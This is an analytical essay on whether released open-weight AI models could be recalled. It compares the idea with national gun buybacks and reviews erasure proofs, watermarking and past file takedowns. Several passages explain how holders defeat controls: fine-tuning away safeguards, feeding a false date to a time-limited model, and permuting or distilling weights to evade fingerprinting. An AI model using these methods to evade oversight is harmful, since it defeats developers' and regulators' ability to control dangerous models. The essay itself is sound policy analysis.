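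The drop in mass shootings is the strongest part of the case for the reforms. The NSW Government cites research that counted thirteen mass shootings in the eighteen years before the reforms and none in the decade after. Piehl, in another comment printed with Reuter and Mouzos's chapter, argues that such events are too rare to support a conclusion. She assumes a 67 per cent chance of a mass shooting in any one year and gives the chance of five years without one as 13.5 per cent. But that figure is 0.67 to the fifth power, which is the chance of a mass shooting in every one of the five years. The chance of none is 0.33 to the fifth power, or about 0.4 per cent.

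The corrected figure makes luck look unlikely, but it depends heavily on the 67 per cent. Most of the thirteen shootings happened in the last ten of the eighteen years. If that cluster was unusual and the normal rate was the two or three shootings of the first eight years, the chance of a decade without one was between 2 and 7 per cent. That is still fairly low, so the ban probably helped. But it did not end mass shootings for good. A man shot dead six members of his family at Osmington, Western Australia, in 2018, and the Bondi attack followed in 2025.

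New Zealand, which took part in the 1996 meeting of police ministers but didn't adopt the reforms, provides mixed evidence. Reuter and Mouzos note that total homicides did not fall there, which they count as a small point in favour of the Australian laws. But the share of homicides involving a gun fell in both countries, which weakens the case that the laws caused the fall in Australia.

The reforms as a whole probably prevented some gun suicides and mass shootings but had little effect on other murders. How much the buyback contributed is unknown. Piehl warns that the Australian results would overstate the effect of a buyback introduced alone, though she allows that a ban may not be politically possible without a buyback. A government that paid to recall AI models without any equivalent of the licensing and storage rules would copy only part of what Australia did.

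### Britain, New Zealand and Canada

Britain's 1997 scheme is a useful test because it targeted handguns, the type of gun used in most British gun crime. After a gunman killed sixteen children and a teacher at Dunblane, Parliament banned almost all handguns in two stages. Owners surrendered 162,353 handguns, about 25,000 fewer than the government had expected, and received roughly £90 million to £95 million in compensation. Police forces still believed that nearly every licensed owner had complied. Part of the shortfall came from people who had permission to own a handgun but never bought one. Other missing guns had gone abroad or were rifles misclassified as handguns.

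Recorded handgun crimes in England and Wales fell from 3,347 in 1996 to 2,636 in 1997–98, then rose to 4,019 in 2000–01, a fifth more than before the ban. New counting rules in 1998 inflated the later figures somewhat, and some of the "handguns" were probably imitations. Leitzel thinks the ban may have helped keep crime down for a while. Even so, the ban is a clear example of selective return, because Britain collected nearly all legal handguns, a type of gun criminals liked, and handgun crime was at least close to its old level within four years.

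New Zealand acted even faster than Australia had. A gunman killed fifty-one people at two Christchurch mosques on 15 March 2019, and Parliament passed its ban on 11 April. By February 2020, owners had surrendered 61,332 banned guns or had them made legal through paid-for gunsmith modifications. The police had estimated that there were between 55,000 and 240,000 banned guns, so this was anywhere from about a quarter of them to all of them. A review commissioned by the police found that even a large investment in better estimates would leave little confidence in them, partly because an owner could turn a legal gun into a banned one by changing a few parts. The level of compliance is therefore unclear, although the opposition's police spokesman, Brett Hudson, told the New Zealand Herald that it was "clear which way this went" (full reaction in Nightingale 2020, *Auditor-General's gun buyback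 report*).

Police did have records of one group, the military-style semi-automatics that owners could keep only with a special licence endorsement. Of these 15,037 guns, owners had handed in 10,009, and another 4,211 were going through dealer claims, exemption applications and similar procedures, which together account for 95 per cent. The Office of the Auditor-General reported that police were following up the remaining 817. Police had collected roughly 51,000 of the other banned guns and could only guess at the total, which they put at up to about 225,000.

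Administering the scheme cost far more than planned. The police budgeted NZ$18 million, based on limited information about Australia's buyback and before they knew what the computer system would cost. They later expected to spend up to NZ$35 million. Compensation was forecast at NZ$120 million, below the NZ$150 million set aside. Administration and compensation together come to about NZ$2,500 for each gun, more than a fifth of it for administration. The Auditor-General found no wasteful spending but could not say whether the scheme was good value, because nobody knew how many banned guns were left.

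Canada has taken much longer. Its government banned more than 1,500 models and variants in May 2020 and had extended the list to over 2,500 by March 2025. Individual owners could not declare their guns for compensation until 19 January 2026, and the declaration period closed on 31 March. By then, 37,869 people had declared more than 67,000 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). The government had set aside money for 136,000, as paNOW's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026) notes.

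The larger total of 142,000 in the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) needs care because it combines 12,000 guns that businesses had already surrendered for destruction, 61,900 that businesses had claimed for, and 68,000 that individuals had only declared, meaning they had promised to hand them over. The strong response from businesses makes sense, since a dealer can do nothing with stock that is illegal to sell.

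The government expected to finish collecting by October 2026 and promised final totals afterwards, but none appear to have been published by early December. Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) puts the surrendered share at 41 per cent. Any such figure depends on an estimate of how many banned firearms there were, because Canada abolished its register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012. The cost is also unclear. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*, from a right-wing outlet hostile to the programme, takes its figure from a departmental disclosure that names no recipients and gives no dates, so it can't be treated as a final total.

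### The buyback after Bondi

Australia's new scheme was supposed to be national. *Albanese Labor Government will establish a National Gun Buyback Scheme* (Prime Minister of Australia) proposed that every state agree to new gun laws by March 2026 and pass them by July, and warned that "gun laws are only as strong as the weakest state". By December, only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory had joined. The others had set up their own schemes or ruled one out, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026).

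The federal government is paying half the compensation in New South Wales and three-quarters in the Australian Capital Territory. The territory's buyback is much smaller, since it has 23,000 registered guns and the new limit affects about 14 per cent of its 7,000 licence holders (SBS News' *ACT signs on to federal firearms buyback scheme* (2026)).

New South Wales is buying guns that it has moved into a more restricted category, such as pump-action and straight-pull rifles, and otherwise legal guns that exceed a new limit on how many one person may own. The limit is four for recreational hunters and generally ten for farmers, pest controllers and target shooters. Collectors and dealers have no limit. The state estimates that the changes affect up to 274,000 guns, or 24 per cent of those on its register, and about 50,000 licence holders, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW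 first to get national gun buyback underway*.

Payments are fixed by type:

| Type of gun | Payment |
|---|---|
| Revolver or centrefire rifle | A$1,000 |
| Semi-automatic handgun or double-barrelled shotgun | A$850 |
| Single-barrelled shotgun | A$650 |
| Rimfire rifle | A$600 |
| Air rifle | A$450 |

From early 2027, owners of guns worth A$3,000 or more will be able to pay for a valuation and receive up to A$10,000.

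An ownership limit also leads to selective return, because each owner can choose which guns to give up. A hunter with seven centrefire rifles gets the same A$1,000 for any of them, and will presumably surrender the three worst and keep four working rifles. Such a scheme can reduce the number of guns thieves find in a safe and stop one person building up an arsenal, but it leaves nearly every owner armed.

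In the first month, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, together about 4 per cent of the guns affected. This low number is so far a poor guide to how many owners will comply. Few police stations were accepting guns at first. Residents of several country towns, including Armidale and Tamworth, have to wait until January, and the state launched the scheme before it had settled who could keep extra guns (Crosby (2026), in *Gun buyback starts before rules are set*). Above all, the new limits are not yet in force, so owners can be paid to surrender guns that they can still legally keep.

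### What raised coverage

The schemes with the highest coverage were those where the state already knew who had the guns.

| Scheme | What the state knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1997–98, handguns | Certificates for legal owners | Nearly all legal handguns, in the view of police |
| New Zealand, 2019–20, military-style semi-automatics | Police records of each gun | 95% collected or accounted for |
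| New Zealand, 2019–20, other banned guns | Licensed owners, but not their guns | At least 23% |
| Canada, 2026, individual owners | Incomplete records | Declarations for about half the number budgeted for |

New Zealand is the best comparison because the same law and deadline applied to both groups of guns. Police could telephone the owners of military-style weapons but had to reach everyone else through advertising. Some of the difference in compliance probably comes from the owners themselves, since people who had applied for a special endorsement and let the police record their guns had already shown they were willing to follow rules. A register therefore lists the people who are easiest to persuade, and a new one set up just before a recall might work less well than these figures suggest.

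Uniform rules matter because guns move across internal borders, so a loophole in one state can undermine the rules in the others. In the 1990s Queensland, alone among the states, briefly let owners take "inoperable" guns off its register. Reuter and Mouzos describe how two dealers sold a substantial number in that condition, and people in other states reassembled them. Anyone can send a model file abroad in minutes, so any country that doesn't join the recall would create a similar loophole.

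The import ban did more to stop new guns replacing surrendered ones than to make owners hand guns in. Imports of military-style guns, the most worrying type, had already fallen from 16,710 in 1993 to 1,686 in 1995, before the ban. In 1997 they were 532. A shortage can also work against a buyback by raising the price criminals will pay. Police in New South Wales later compared five guns and found that four sold illegally for at least four times their shop price. Owners who accepted the market value in 1996 could in principle have got far more from a criminal. That so many took the official price suggests that most were obeying the law rather than looking for the best offer.

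Obedience of this kind depends on people believing that the law will take effect. In Canada, owners had declared just over 51,000 guns eight days before the deadline for declarations, and more than 67,000 by the deadline itself. Anyone who missed it lost the compensation. The deadline for giving up the guns, however, kept moving. The government had extended the amnesty several times before the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban, and it now runs until 90 days after the court's decision. In *Yukon Government reminds Yukoners federal firearms amnesty extends beyond October 30* (2026), the Government of Yukon said it did not expect that decision before mid-2027. In *REMINDER*, a notice from a Canadian gun-rights group, Wilson (2026) told members that they could let the old date pass "without worry". Long sentences don't seem to be essential, since Australia's courts were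 lenient with unlicensed owners, but owners there did at least know that the ban was final.

Political consent may explain much of the rest. In a 1997 survey, more than 95 per cent of Australians knew about the new laws and 56 per cent strongly favoured them. Coverage seems to have been lower in New South Wales and Queensland, where the shooters' lobby was more prominent, than in Tasmania, where the massacre happened. In Canada, Alberta's government opposed the programme from the start. The Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* lists 7,334 guns declared by owners in Alberta and 15,600 in British Columbia, which has only slightly more people.

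Compensation helps win consent only if owners think it is fair. One opponent of the New South Wales scheme told the New England Times (2026) that the payments amounted to "state sanctified theft". People who downloaded a model for free would have less reason to complain about the price. But some see open models as the only AI they can truly own, and they would be at least as hard to persuade as the gun owners.

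## Why handing over a copy does not remove it

A farmer who surrendered a semi-automatic rifle in 1997 no longer had it, but someone who surrenders a hard drive with a model on it may still have the same file on a laptop, in last night's backup or on a friend's computer. Even an honest holder may keep a copy, because backup software copies files automatically and people forget what it has saved. Surrender therefore cannot be relied on to remove a file from the holder's possession.

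### Rival and non-rival goods

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A rifle is rival, since only one person can fire it at a time and whoever gives it away no longer has it. Model weights are non-rival, because thousands of people can run their own copies at once and a holder who gives someone a copy still has one.

Each banned gun that Australian police destroyed left one fewer in private hands, even though the total number was uncertain. In a recall of model files, the share of copies handed in would mean little, because a holder can make a spare before surrendering anything. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which can be copied in a little over an hour at 200 megabytes a second, a typical speed for an external drive.

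The state therefore needs a holder to delete every copy and promise not to get another. A clerk can inspect a rifle and pay for it on the spot, but no one can check that a file is gone from every place it might be stored.

A hosted model is also non-rival, but it is excludable, meaning its provider can keep people from using it. A provider that publishes the weights gives up most of that power, and a recall would have to restore it.

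### Three meanings of "cannot be undone"

NTIA wrote in a 2024 report that developers who publish a model's weights "cannot rescind access" to them. Elsewhere in the report it was more cautious, calling it "difficult" to reverse the release of weights that are already widely available. It concluded that restrictions would work best on models that developers had not yet widely released. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, commented to NTIA that most things people post publicly stay obscure unless large platforms spread them. That leaves some hope of recovering a model that only a dozen people downloaded.

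Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the claim without NTIA's qualification in a July 2026 post, writing that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) reports that one of the post's footnotes quotes the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, on how people can strip the safeguards from released models and pass on copies where nobody can monitor them. This is good evidence that the developer loses control, but it does not show that nobody could reduce the number of copies.

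Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in people worrying about open ones, although Amodei denies that the company ever wanted open models banned. But its opponents in this debate largely agree about irreversibility. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), backed by companies including Nvidia and Meta, accepts that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, who founded the Drupal software project and firmly supports open weights, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release.

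With both camps agreed, what remains unclear is what they have agreed to. Undoing a release could mean any of three things.

The weakest sense of removal is withdrawal, which means that **nobody supplies the file any more**. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a release as impossible to roll back, but adds that halting downloads can still slow the spread. Amodei's sentence is therefore too strong if taken literally, although any holder can start supplying the weights again.

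A recall has the more demanding aim of ensuring that **no copies remain**. Amodei presumably had this in mind, and here the pessimism is justified. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing copies they already have. They compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

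The last possibility is that copies survive but **nobody can make practical use of them**. Some models fall out of use on their own as better ones come out. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers speed this up by replacing a dangerous model with a safer version. This should work on people who only want a good free model, but those who prefer the old model because it helps with things the new one refuses to do would have no reason to switch.

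A gun owner who hands in a gun at a police station no longer has it and can no longer use it, so the handover satisfies both of the stronger meanings. With a model, practical use could end while copies still exist. A state could aim only for that, or it could try to get the copies deleted, which it would need some way to check.

### Proving that one device is empty

Cryptographers have studied a narrow version of this checking problem since 2010. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) defines a proof of secure erasure as a protocol in which a verifier exchanges messages with a device and gets evidence that the device has erased its memory during the exchange. These protocols work by filling the memory with other data.

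Imagine a device that can store only eight bits, all of them taken up by a piece of a banned file.

1. An inspector tosses a coin eight times and sends the device the result, say 01101110.
2. The device has room for exactly eight bits, so storing the new ones overwrites the old.
3. Once all eight have arrived, the inspector asks for them back.
4. If the device returns 01101110, it must have been holding all eight random bits at once, which left no space for the banned file.

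An eight-bit device rigged to keep three bits of the file has room for only five of the random bits. It has to guess the other three, and gets them all right one time in eight. Every further bit it keeps halves that chance. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6.5 trillion bits, and the odds against keeping even 100 of them undetected are about 10<sup>30</sup> to one. The bits have to be random because a device could compress a predictable sequence and use the space saved to keep part of the file.

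*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) gives the general condition for secure erasure. At some point in the exchange, the verifier and the device must hold the same value, and that value must be as large as all the memory the device can write to.

Sending random data back and forth is slow for a large disk. A terabyte takes about 22 hours each way at 100 megabits a second. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) explains that in the first protocol, which Perito and Tsudik published in 2010, the device sends back only a short checksum of the random data, using the last bits it received as the key. Since the key comes last, the device can't compute the checksum as the data arrives and has to store everything first. A year later, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published a version in which the verifier also sends less. It sends only a small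 random number, from which the device computes enough material to fill its memory. The verifier then asks about parts of that material and requires answers faster than a device that hadn't stored them could recompute them.

All of these protocols fail if another machine can do the work for the device. Most designs therefore assume that the device is isolated, which an inspector might arrange by disconnecting it from every network. Bursuc and colleagues relax this assumption and prove that their protocols work as long as communication with the other machine is relatively slow.

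An inspector could not learn from any of this whether a copy exists somewhere else. Suppose two holders have identical laptops, and one also has a second copy on a drive in the attic. Both laptops receive the same random bits and return the same answers. The inspector sees the same exchange in both houses, so no improvement to the protocol can reveal which holder has the drive. The holder without the drive could also pass the test honestly and download the model again from a foreign site that evening.

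Proofs of secure erasure are still useful when the device must stay intact, for example when a company returns rented servers that once held the model. If somebody surrenders a drive to the police, shredding it is a simpler way to destroy the data.

### Quantum certified deletion

According to *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025), someone who has sent ordinary information, encrypted or not, can never be sure that the recipient has deleted it. Quantum physics offers a way around this, but only if the sender protected the information from the start.

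Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, explain certified deletion with a locked safe. If I lend you a locked safe and you return it before you ever get the key, I know you have lost the contents for good. But if I lend you an encrypted computer file, you could return it, keep a copy and wait for the key to leak. Quantum states cannot in general be copied, so a message encrypted in them behaves more like the safe.

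In their scheme the sender prepares a string of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and stores a random bit in each in one of two ways. Reading a qubit the same way it was stored gives the right bit, while reading it the other way gives a random result and destroys the original. The qubits stored the first way supply a mask that hides the message, and those stored the second way serve as checks. The recipient does not know which qubits are which.

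To delete the message, the recipient reads every qubit in the second way and sends the results back. This destroys the mask and produces the correct check bits, which satisfy the sender. A dishonest recipient could keep the mask by reading every qubit in the first way, but would then have to guess the check bits. With twenty check bits and noiseless equipment, the guess would succeed about once in a million attempts.

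The sender must withhold the key until the proof of deletion arrives, because a recipient who has both the key and the qubits can read the message and still produce a convincing proof. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* describes the same weakness in a related scheme, in which a dishonest recipient can take the secret and then issue a valid certificate.

Everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model is in that recipient's position. They have had the weights in readable, copyable form since the download finished, and no later quantum step can change that. Releasing future models under quantum encryption would not help much either, because a computer has to read the weights to run the model. Broadbent and Islam suggest that researchers might one day combine certified deletion with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. For now,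 certified deletion suits stored data better than data in use. *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026), for instance, describes a cloud service that holds an encrypted file and can either prove that it has deleted the file or pass it on to someone who can decrypt it, but cannot do both. A developer might want that for weights it has not yet released.

### Sworn statements and audits

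Governments often do without proof of compliance. A recall could require each holder to swear that they have deleted every copy, with a penalty for lying. But the government would then be paying for a sworn statement, rather than for the removal of the item as in a gun buyback.

Let P be the payment, V the value to the owner of keeping the item, F the fine, and q the chance of getting caught. A gun owner has to choose between the gun and the money, so a purely self-interested owner surrenders the gun if P is greater than V − qF. The holder of a model can sign the statement, take the money and keep a copy. A holder who deletes the model gets P, while one who lies gets P + V − qF. Since the payment is the same either way, a purely self-interested holder deletes the model only if qF is greater than V.

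Suppose a copy is worth $200 to its holder, the fine for lying is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 1 per cent. The expected fine is $100, so the holder gains by lying, whether the state offers $50 or $5,000. Making liars who are caught repay a $5,000 payment adds only $50 to the expected penalty, and the total of $150 is still less than the copy is worth. The chance of detection may be even lower than 1 per cent, since a copy on a disk gives no outward sign of its existence.

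Most people don't reason like this. Many would not lie under oath for $200, and Australia's gun owners seem to have handed in their guns mostly because the law required it. Sworn statements would probably get many ordinary holders to delete their copies. But the state would then be relying on honesty, and the people it most wants to reach are the least likely to be honest. Promises about open models already have a poor record. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence explicitly prohibited this.

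Large organisations are easier to check. A company keeps records of its servers and cloud accounts, and hiding a model usually requires several people to keep quiet. An auditor could search the storage, question the engineers, and run erasure proofs on machines that the company is retiring. If the company keeps backups for a year and the recall allows ninety days, the model will survive in the backups unless somebody finds and deletes it. Even a thorough audit covers only the organisation's own systems, so it could miss a copy that an engineer took home on a drive.

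Audits also face the problem of selective return. Amodei argued against banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, saying that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The same objection applies to auditing those businesses when the concern is deliberate misuse.

### Recognising copies and derivatives

The simplest way for an investigator searching a disk to identify a model file is by its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file. Identical files always have the same hash, and for practical purposes different files never do. Anyone can compute the hash of a published model, so exact matching needs no preparation before release.

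Hash matching is also easy to defeat, even without quantizing the model. Slightly changing one of its 405 billion weights gives the file a different hash. So does saving the model in another format or putting it in a compressed archive, which holders do for ordinary reasons.

Comparing the weights as numbers works better than comparing hashes. Rounding 0.4127 to 0.41 and −1.3052 to −1.31 produces an unrelated hash, but the numbers are still plainly related. Light fine-tuning leaves a strong resemblance too. But a holder who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its weights without changing its output. For example, a tiny network might compute 2*f*(3*x*) + 5*f*(*x*) for some fixed function *f*. Swapping the two terms gives 5*f*(*x*) + 2*f*(3*x*), which has the same output for every input. A layer with 1,000 such units has more than 10<sup>2,500</sup> possible orderings. An investigator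 can often undo the shuffle by matching units with similar weights, though this gets harder the more the holder has trained the model since. A model made by distillation may share no weights with the original at all.

A developer can also watermark the weights with a deliberate pattern that someone who knows about it can detect later. Unlike a hash, a watermark must be added before release, because copies already downloaded won't have it. The UK AI Security Institute thinks that with some effort people can get around both watermarks and methods of tracing a model's ancestry, but it compares their value to that of fingerprinting in criminal forensics. It thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to adopt them.

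That comparison seems about right, because a fingerprint helps the police when they already have a suspect or a scene. A match can likewise show that a file descends from a banned model, but fingerprinting can't find a file on a disk that nobody searches or inside an archive that nobody can decrypt. The list of files to recognise would also keep growing. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable the safeguards, and note that open models often pass through many rounds of modification in different countries. And the legal definition would need a threshold of resemblance that excluded harmless derivatives, such as a hospital's.

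### Weights designed to expire

Training a model to refuse all requests after a certain date would not reliably disable copies that can't be collected. The model has no clock and gets the date only from the text it receives, so a user can supply an earlier one. A user could also train the refusal away. The UK AI Security Institute reports that a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can remove any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make removing them burdensome.

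Encryption is a more serious option. The developer publishes only encrypted weights, and approved chips hold the keys and decrypt the weights without revealing them. The chips need new permission from the developer at regular intervals, such as every month. If the model proves dangerous, the developer stops giving permission, and every encrypted copy becomes useless. That would undo the release in the third sense, without the developer having to find anyone who has a copy.

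This has to be in place before release, because it does nothing about readable weights that are already circulating. Controls on the hardware needed to run those are a separate matter. It is also fragile because weights are non-rival. One person who extracts the readable weights from one chip can share them with everyone, and the permissions then no longer matter. The developer also loses much of what makes open weights attractive, because outsiders can't freely inspect or modify weights they can't read. Many developers would probably choose to host the model themselves instead.

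A developer can avoid some of this by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. In research by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, filtering harmful material out of the training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. The method is not dependable yet. Casper and colleagues cite work that found one version of it ineffective for gpt-oss, and they say it is still unclear whether filtering can remove harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. Where filtering works, every copy lacks the same knowledge, so the number of copies matters much less.

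## What happened when released files were withdrawn

No government appears to have tried to collect every copy of a published AI model. But companies, universities, websites and courts have tried to withdraw files that people already had, including leaked weights, source code, research datasets, image models and a security tool. Australia also faces a dangerous file, the digital design for a 3D-printed gun. None of these efforts paid holders, so none was a buyback. Their results are also harder to measure than a buyback's, because researchers could count only what they found in public.

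### Leaks and copyright notices

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. The next month someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was easy to get through several torrents. In June, two US senators complained that the full model had appeared online within days and was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

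Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice on 20 March 2023 (Meta, 2023). Under American law, a site that receives such a notice usually removes the material without waiting for a court. Meta named one repository, a project folder that other users can copy, and added that most or all of the copies were probably infringing too. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the repository and all its copies, 403 repositories in total.

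The 403 repositories that GitHub removed may not all have contained the model, because Meta objected to "facilitating" downloads as well as to hosting the weights. A repository with only a link or a download script would have counted. GitHub had no power over the torrents, and nobody seems to have counted the copies that survived. Interest in them probably faded, because Meta later published stronger Llama models that anyone could download.

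The leak of Anthropic's Claude Code is better documented. Claude Code is a programming tool that runs on the user's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's hosted models. Outside developers had reverse-engineered it before the leak, and Anthropic had responded with a takedown notice, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 512,000 lines of the source code in an update, but no model weights. The University of Hong Kong's *Claude’s code* (2026) reports that a post linking to the code had more than 29 million views by early the next day.

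Anthropic's first attempt to remove the copies was far too broad. In *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, Jenkins (2026) explains that GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate copies of a project that Anthropic had made public. Within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 copies of it, which left out almost 99 per cent of the repositories GitHub had disabled. (The title refers to 8,100 notices, but GitHub received only 2,661 in the whole of 2025, so 8,100 must be the number of repositories.) A recall that covered every model listed on a hosting site as a derivative of the recalled one could easily make the same mistake and remove harmless models.

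Meanwhile, the developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language overnight. About 100,000 people bookmarked the new version, which grew faster than any earlier repository on GitHub. It was still on GitHub when Jenkins wrote a month later, and no court had decided whether it infringed Anthropic's copyright.

According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), the takedowns reached direct copies but missed the rewritten versions, which survived on decentralised platforms outside American jurisdiction. Jurisdiction can't be the whole explanation, because the best-known rewrite stayed on GitHub, an American site. *Vibe Coding* also points to a weakness in Anthropic's legal position, since copyright requires a human author and AI had written most or all of the recent code. Nobody can translate a model's weights into another language overnight,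 but distillation could get around a takedown in much the same way.

### Datasets that outlived their download pages

Two research datasets provide better evidence about derivatives. MS-Celeb-1M was a face-recognition dataset from Microsoft, and DukeMTMC consisted of videos recorded on Duke University's campus. Both were popular with researchers until an outside investigation criticised how their makers had gathered the data and how others were using it. In April 2019 the makers closed the download pages without being ordered to, but they did not try to contact people who already had the data.

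Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), found the original MS-Celeb-1M still available in two public archives after its withdrawal. They also found five derived datasets that contained its images and twenty GitHub repositories with models trained on it. They couldn't find the original DukeMTMC, but two datasets derived from it were still available.

They also measured use by reading about a fifth of the papers that cited either dataset or a known derivative and recording which ones had used the data. Among the sampled papers published in 2020, the year after the retractions, 54 used MS-Celeb-1M and 73 used DukeMTMC. Multiplying by five gives totals of roughly 270 and 365. These are minimum figures because the list of derivatives was incomplete and the researchers looked only at published papers. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets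 are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team had counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal.

After the DukeMTMC dataset was withdrawn, researchers still used its data heavily, mostly through a derivative that someone had cropped for a different task. Anyone who searched only for the original would have concluded that the withdrawal had completely succeeded. A model recall could wrongly appear successful for the same reason if it counted only exact copies.

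The people who kept using these datasets published under their own names, and many probably didn't know that anything was wrong. Microsoft told a journalist only that "the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking the university's research-ethics rules, but not through the dataset's official channels. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M had prohibited redistribution, but it disappeared along with the website. The retractions are therefore a fair test of ending supply, but they are weak evidence of how a ban would work. A law with a clear deadline would presumably have stopped many of these researchers, since journals could have refused their papers.

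There is some evidence that use of MS-Celeb-1M later fell. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that only four GitHub projects were using it in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had identified. That would be a fall of about 80 per cent, but the two counts are not really comparable. The earlier team looked for models trained on the dataset, while the later one searched Google for the dataset's name and "GitHub". The later study also describes the dataset as no longer publicly available, although Peng and colleagues had found it in two places. Some decline is plausible because researchers move on to newer data, but a weaker search could also explain the lower count.

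### Image models that moved to another site

Civitai is the most active site for sharing image models. In May 2025 it banned models that imitate real people, which users had relied on to make pornography of those people without their consent. No court had ordered the ban. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation.

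The models had already spread widely. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected data on 231,252 models that were on Civitai in January 2025. Nearly all were adapters, small files that change what a larger image model produces, and about 15 per cent of the adapters, or about 33,000, imitated particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) gives a similar figure of more than 34,000 across Civitai and Hugging Face, the overwhelming majority on Civitai.

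404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 such models after the ban. This higher number may reflect both later uploads and a different way of counting. By then, users had organised to save the models and re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. The reporter established this using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, which included each file's hash.

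About a tenth of the deleted models were therefore publicly available again within months. The true share is probably higher, because the reporter checked only one site and could match only unaltered files. The figure also excludes copies that people kept privately. Hugging Face later took some material down. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that most users from an earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts, but that some or all of their content was gone.

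Civitai had promised uploaders "a short period of time" before it removed the models, and the effort to archive them sped up as soon as it announced the policy. A government recall would risk the same response. A gun buyback needs a notice period so that owners can get to a police station, but if a government announces a deadline for model files while they are still available, people will know how long they have to download them.

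Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied more broadly how image models survive bans. They searched eight hosting sites for models whose makers advertised uses that the sites prohibit or restrict, and had found 23,947 by the end of May 2026. "Harmful" is a loose word for this collection, since three-quarters of the models were for sexual or nude images and more than a third were for copying somebody's intellectual property. About 41 per cent had mirrors on other sites. About 12 per cent, possibly including some of the mirrored models, were no longer on their original site but remained available through an aggregator that publishes no content policy. Many models appeared on the aggregator on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened an earlier set of rules.

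About 2,900 of the models that Wang and colleagues found, or 12 per cent, had been banned. The share of banned models that survived can't be calculated from their data, because they could not see the banned models that had vanished. The survival rate would be 90 per cent if the sites had banned 3,200 models in all, but only 10 per cent if they had banned 29,000.

The same study suggests that Civitai's ban reduced the open supply. Only 935 of the models were advertised as imitating real people, compared with more than 30,000 on Civitai alone before the ban. The two studies used very different methods, and Wang and colleagues would have missed any model with an uninformative description. Still, such models are now much harder for a casual user to find. That is some help to many of the people whose likenesses were on the site, even though the files still exist.

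### The campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike

The best evidence that a widely copied file can be suppressed comes from Cobalt Strike, a program that security professionals use to test network defences by simulating attacks. It dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra bought it in 2020. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes criminals downloading pirated versions from illegal marketplaces. SecurityWeek reports that state-sponsored groups have abused it too.

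Nobody has published an estimate of how many pirated copies there were, but Microsoft says that hackers used them over two years to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices. In 2021, attackers used one to help cripple the computer systems of Ireland's health service.

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York authorised Microsoft, Fortra and an association of health organisations to seize the domain names of servers hosting pirated copies of Cobalt Strike and take the servers offline, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft and Fortra crack down on malicious Cobalt Strike servers* (2023). Internet providers and computer emergency teams helped to find and remove the infrastructure, according to SC Media. In July 2024 a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, and the providers shut down 593 of them, or 86 per cent.

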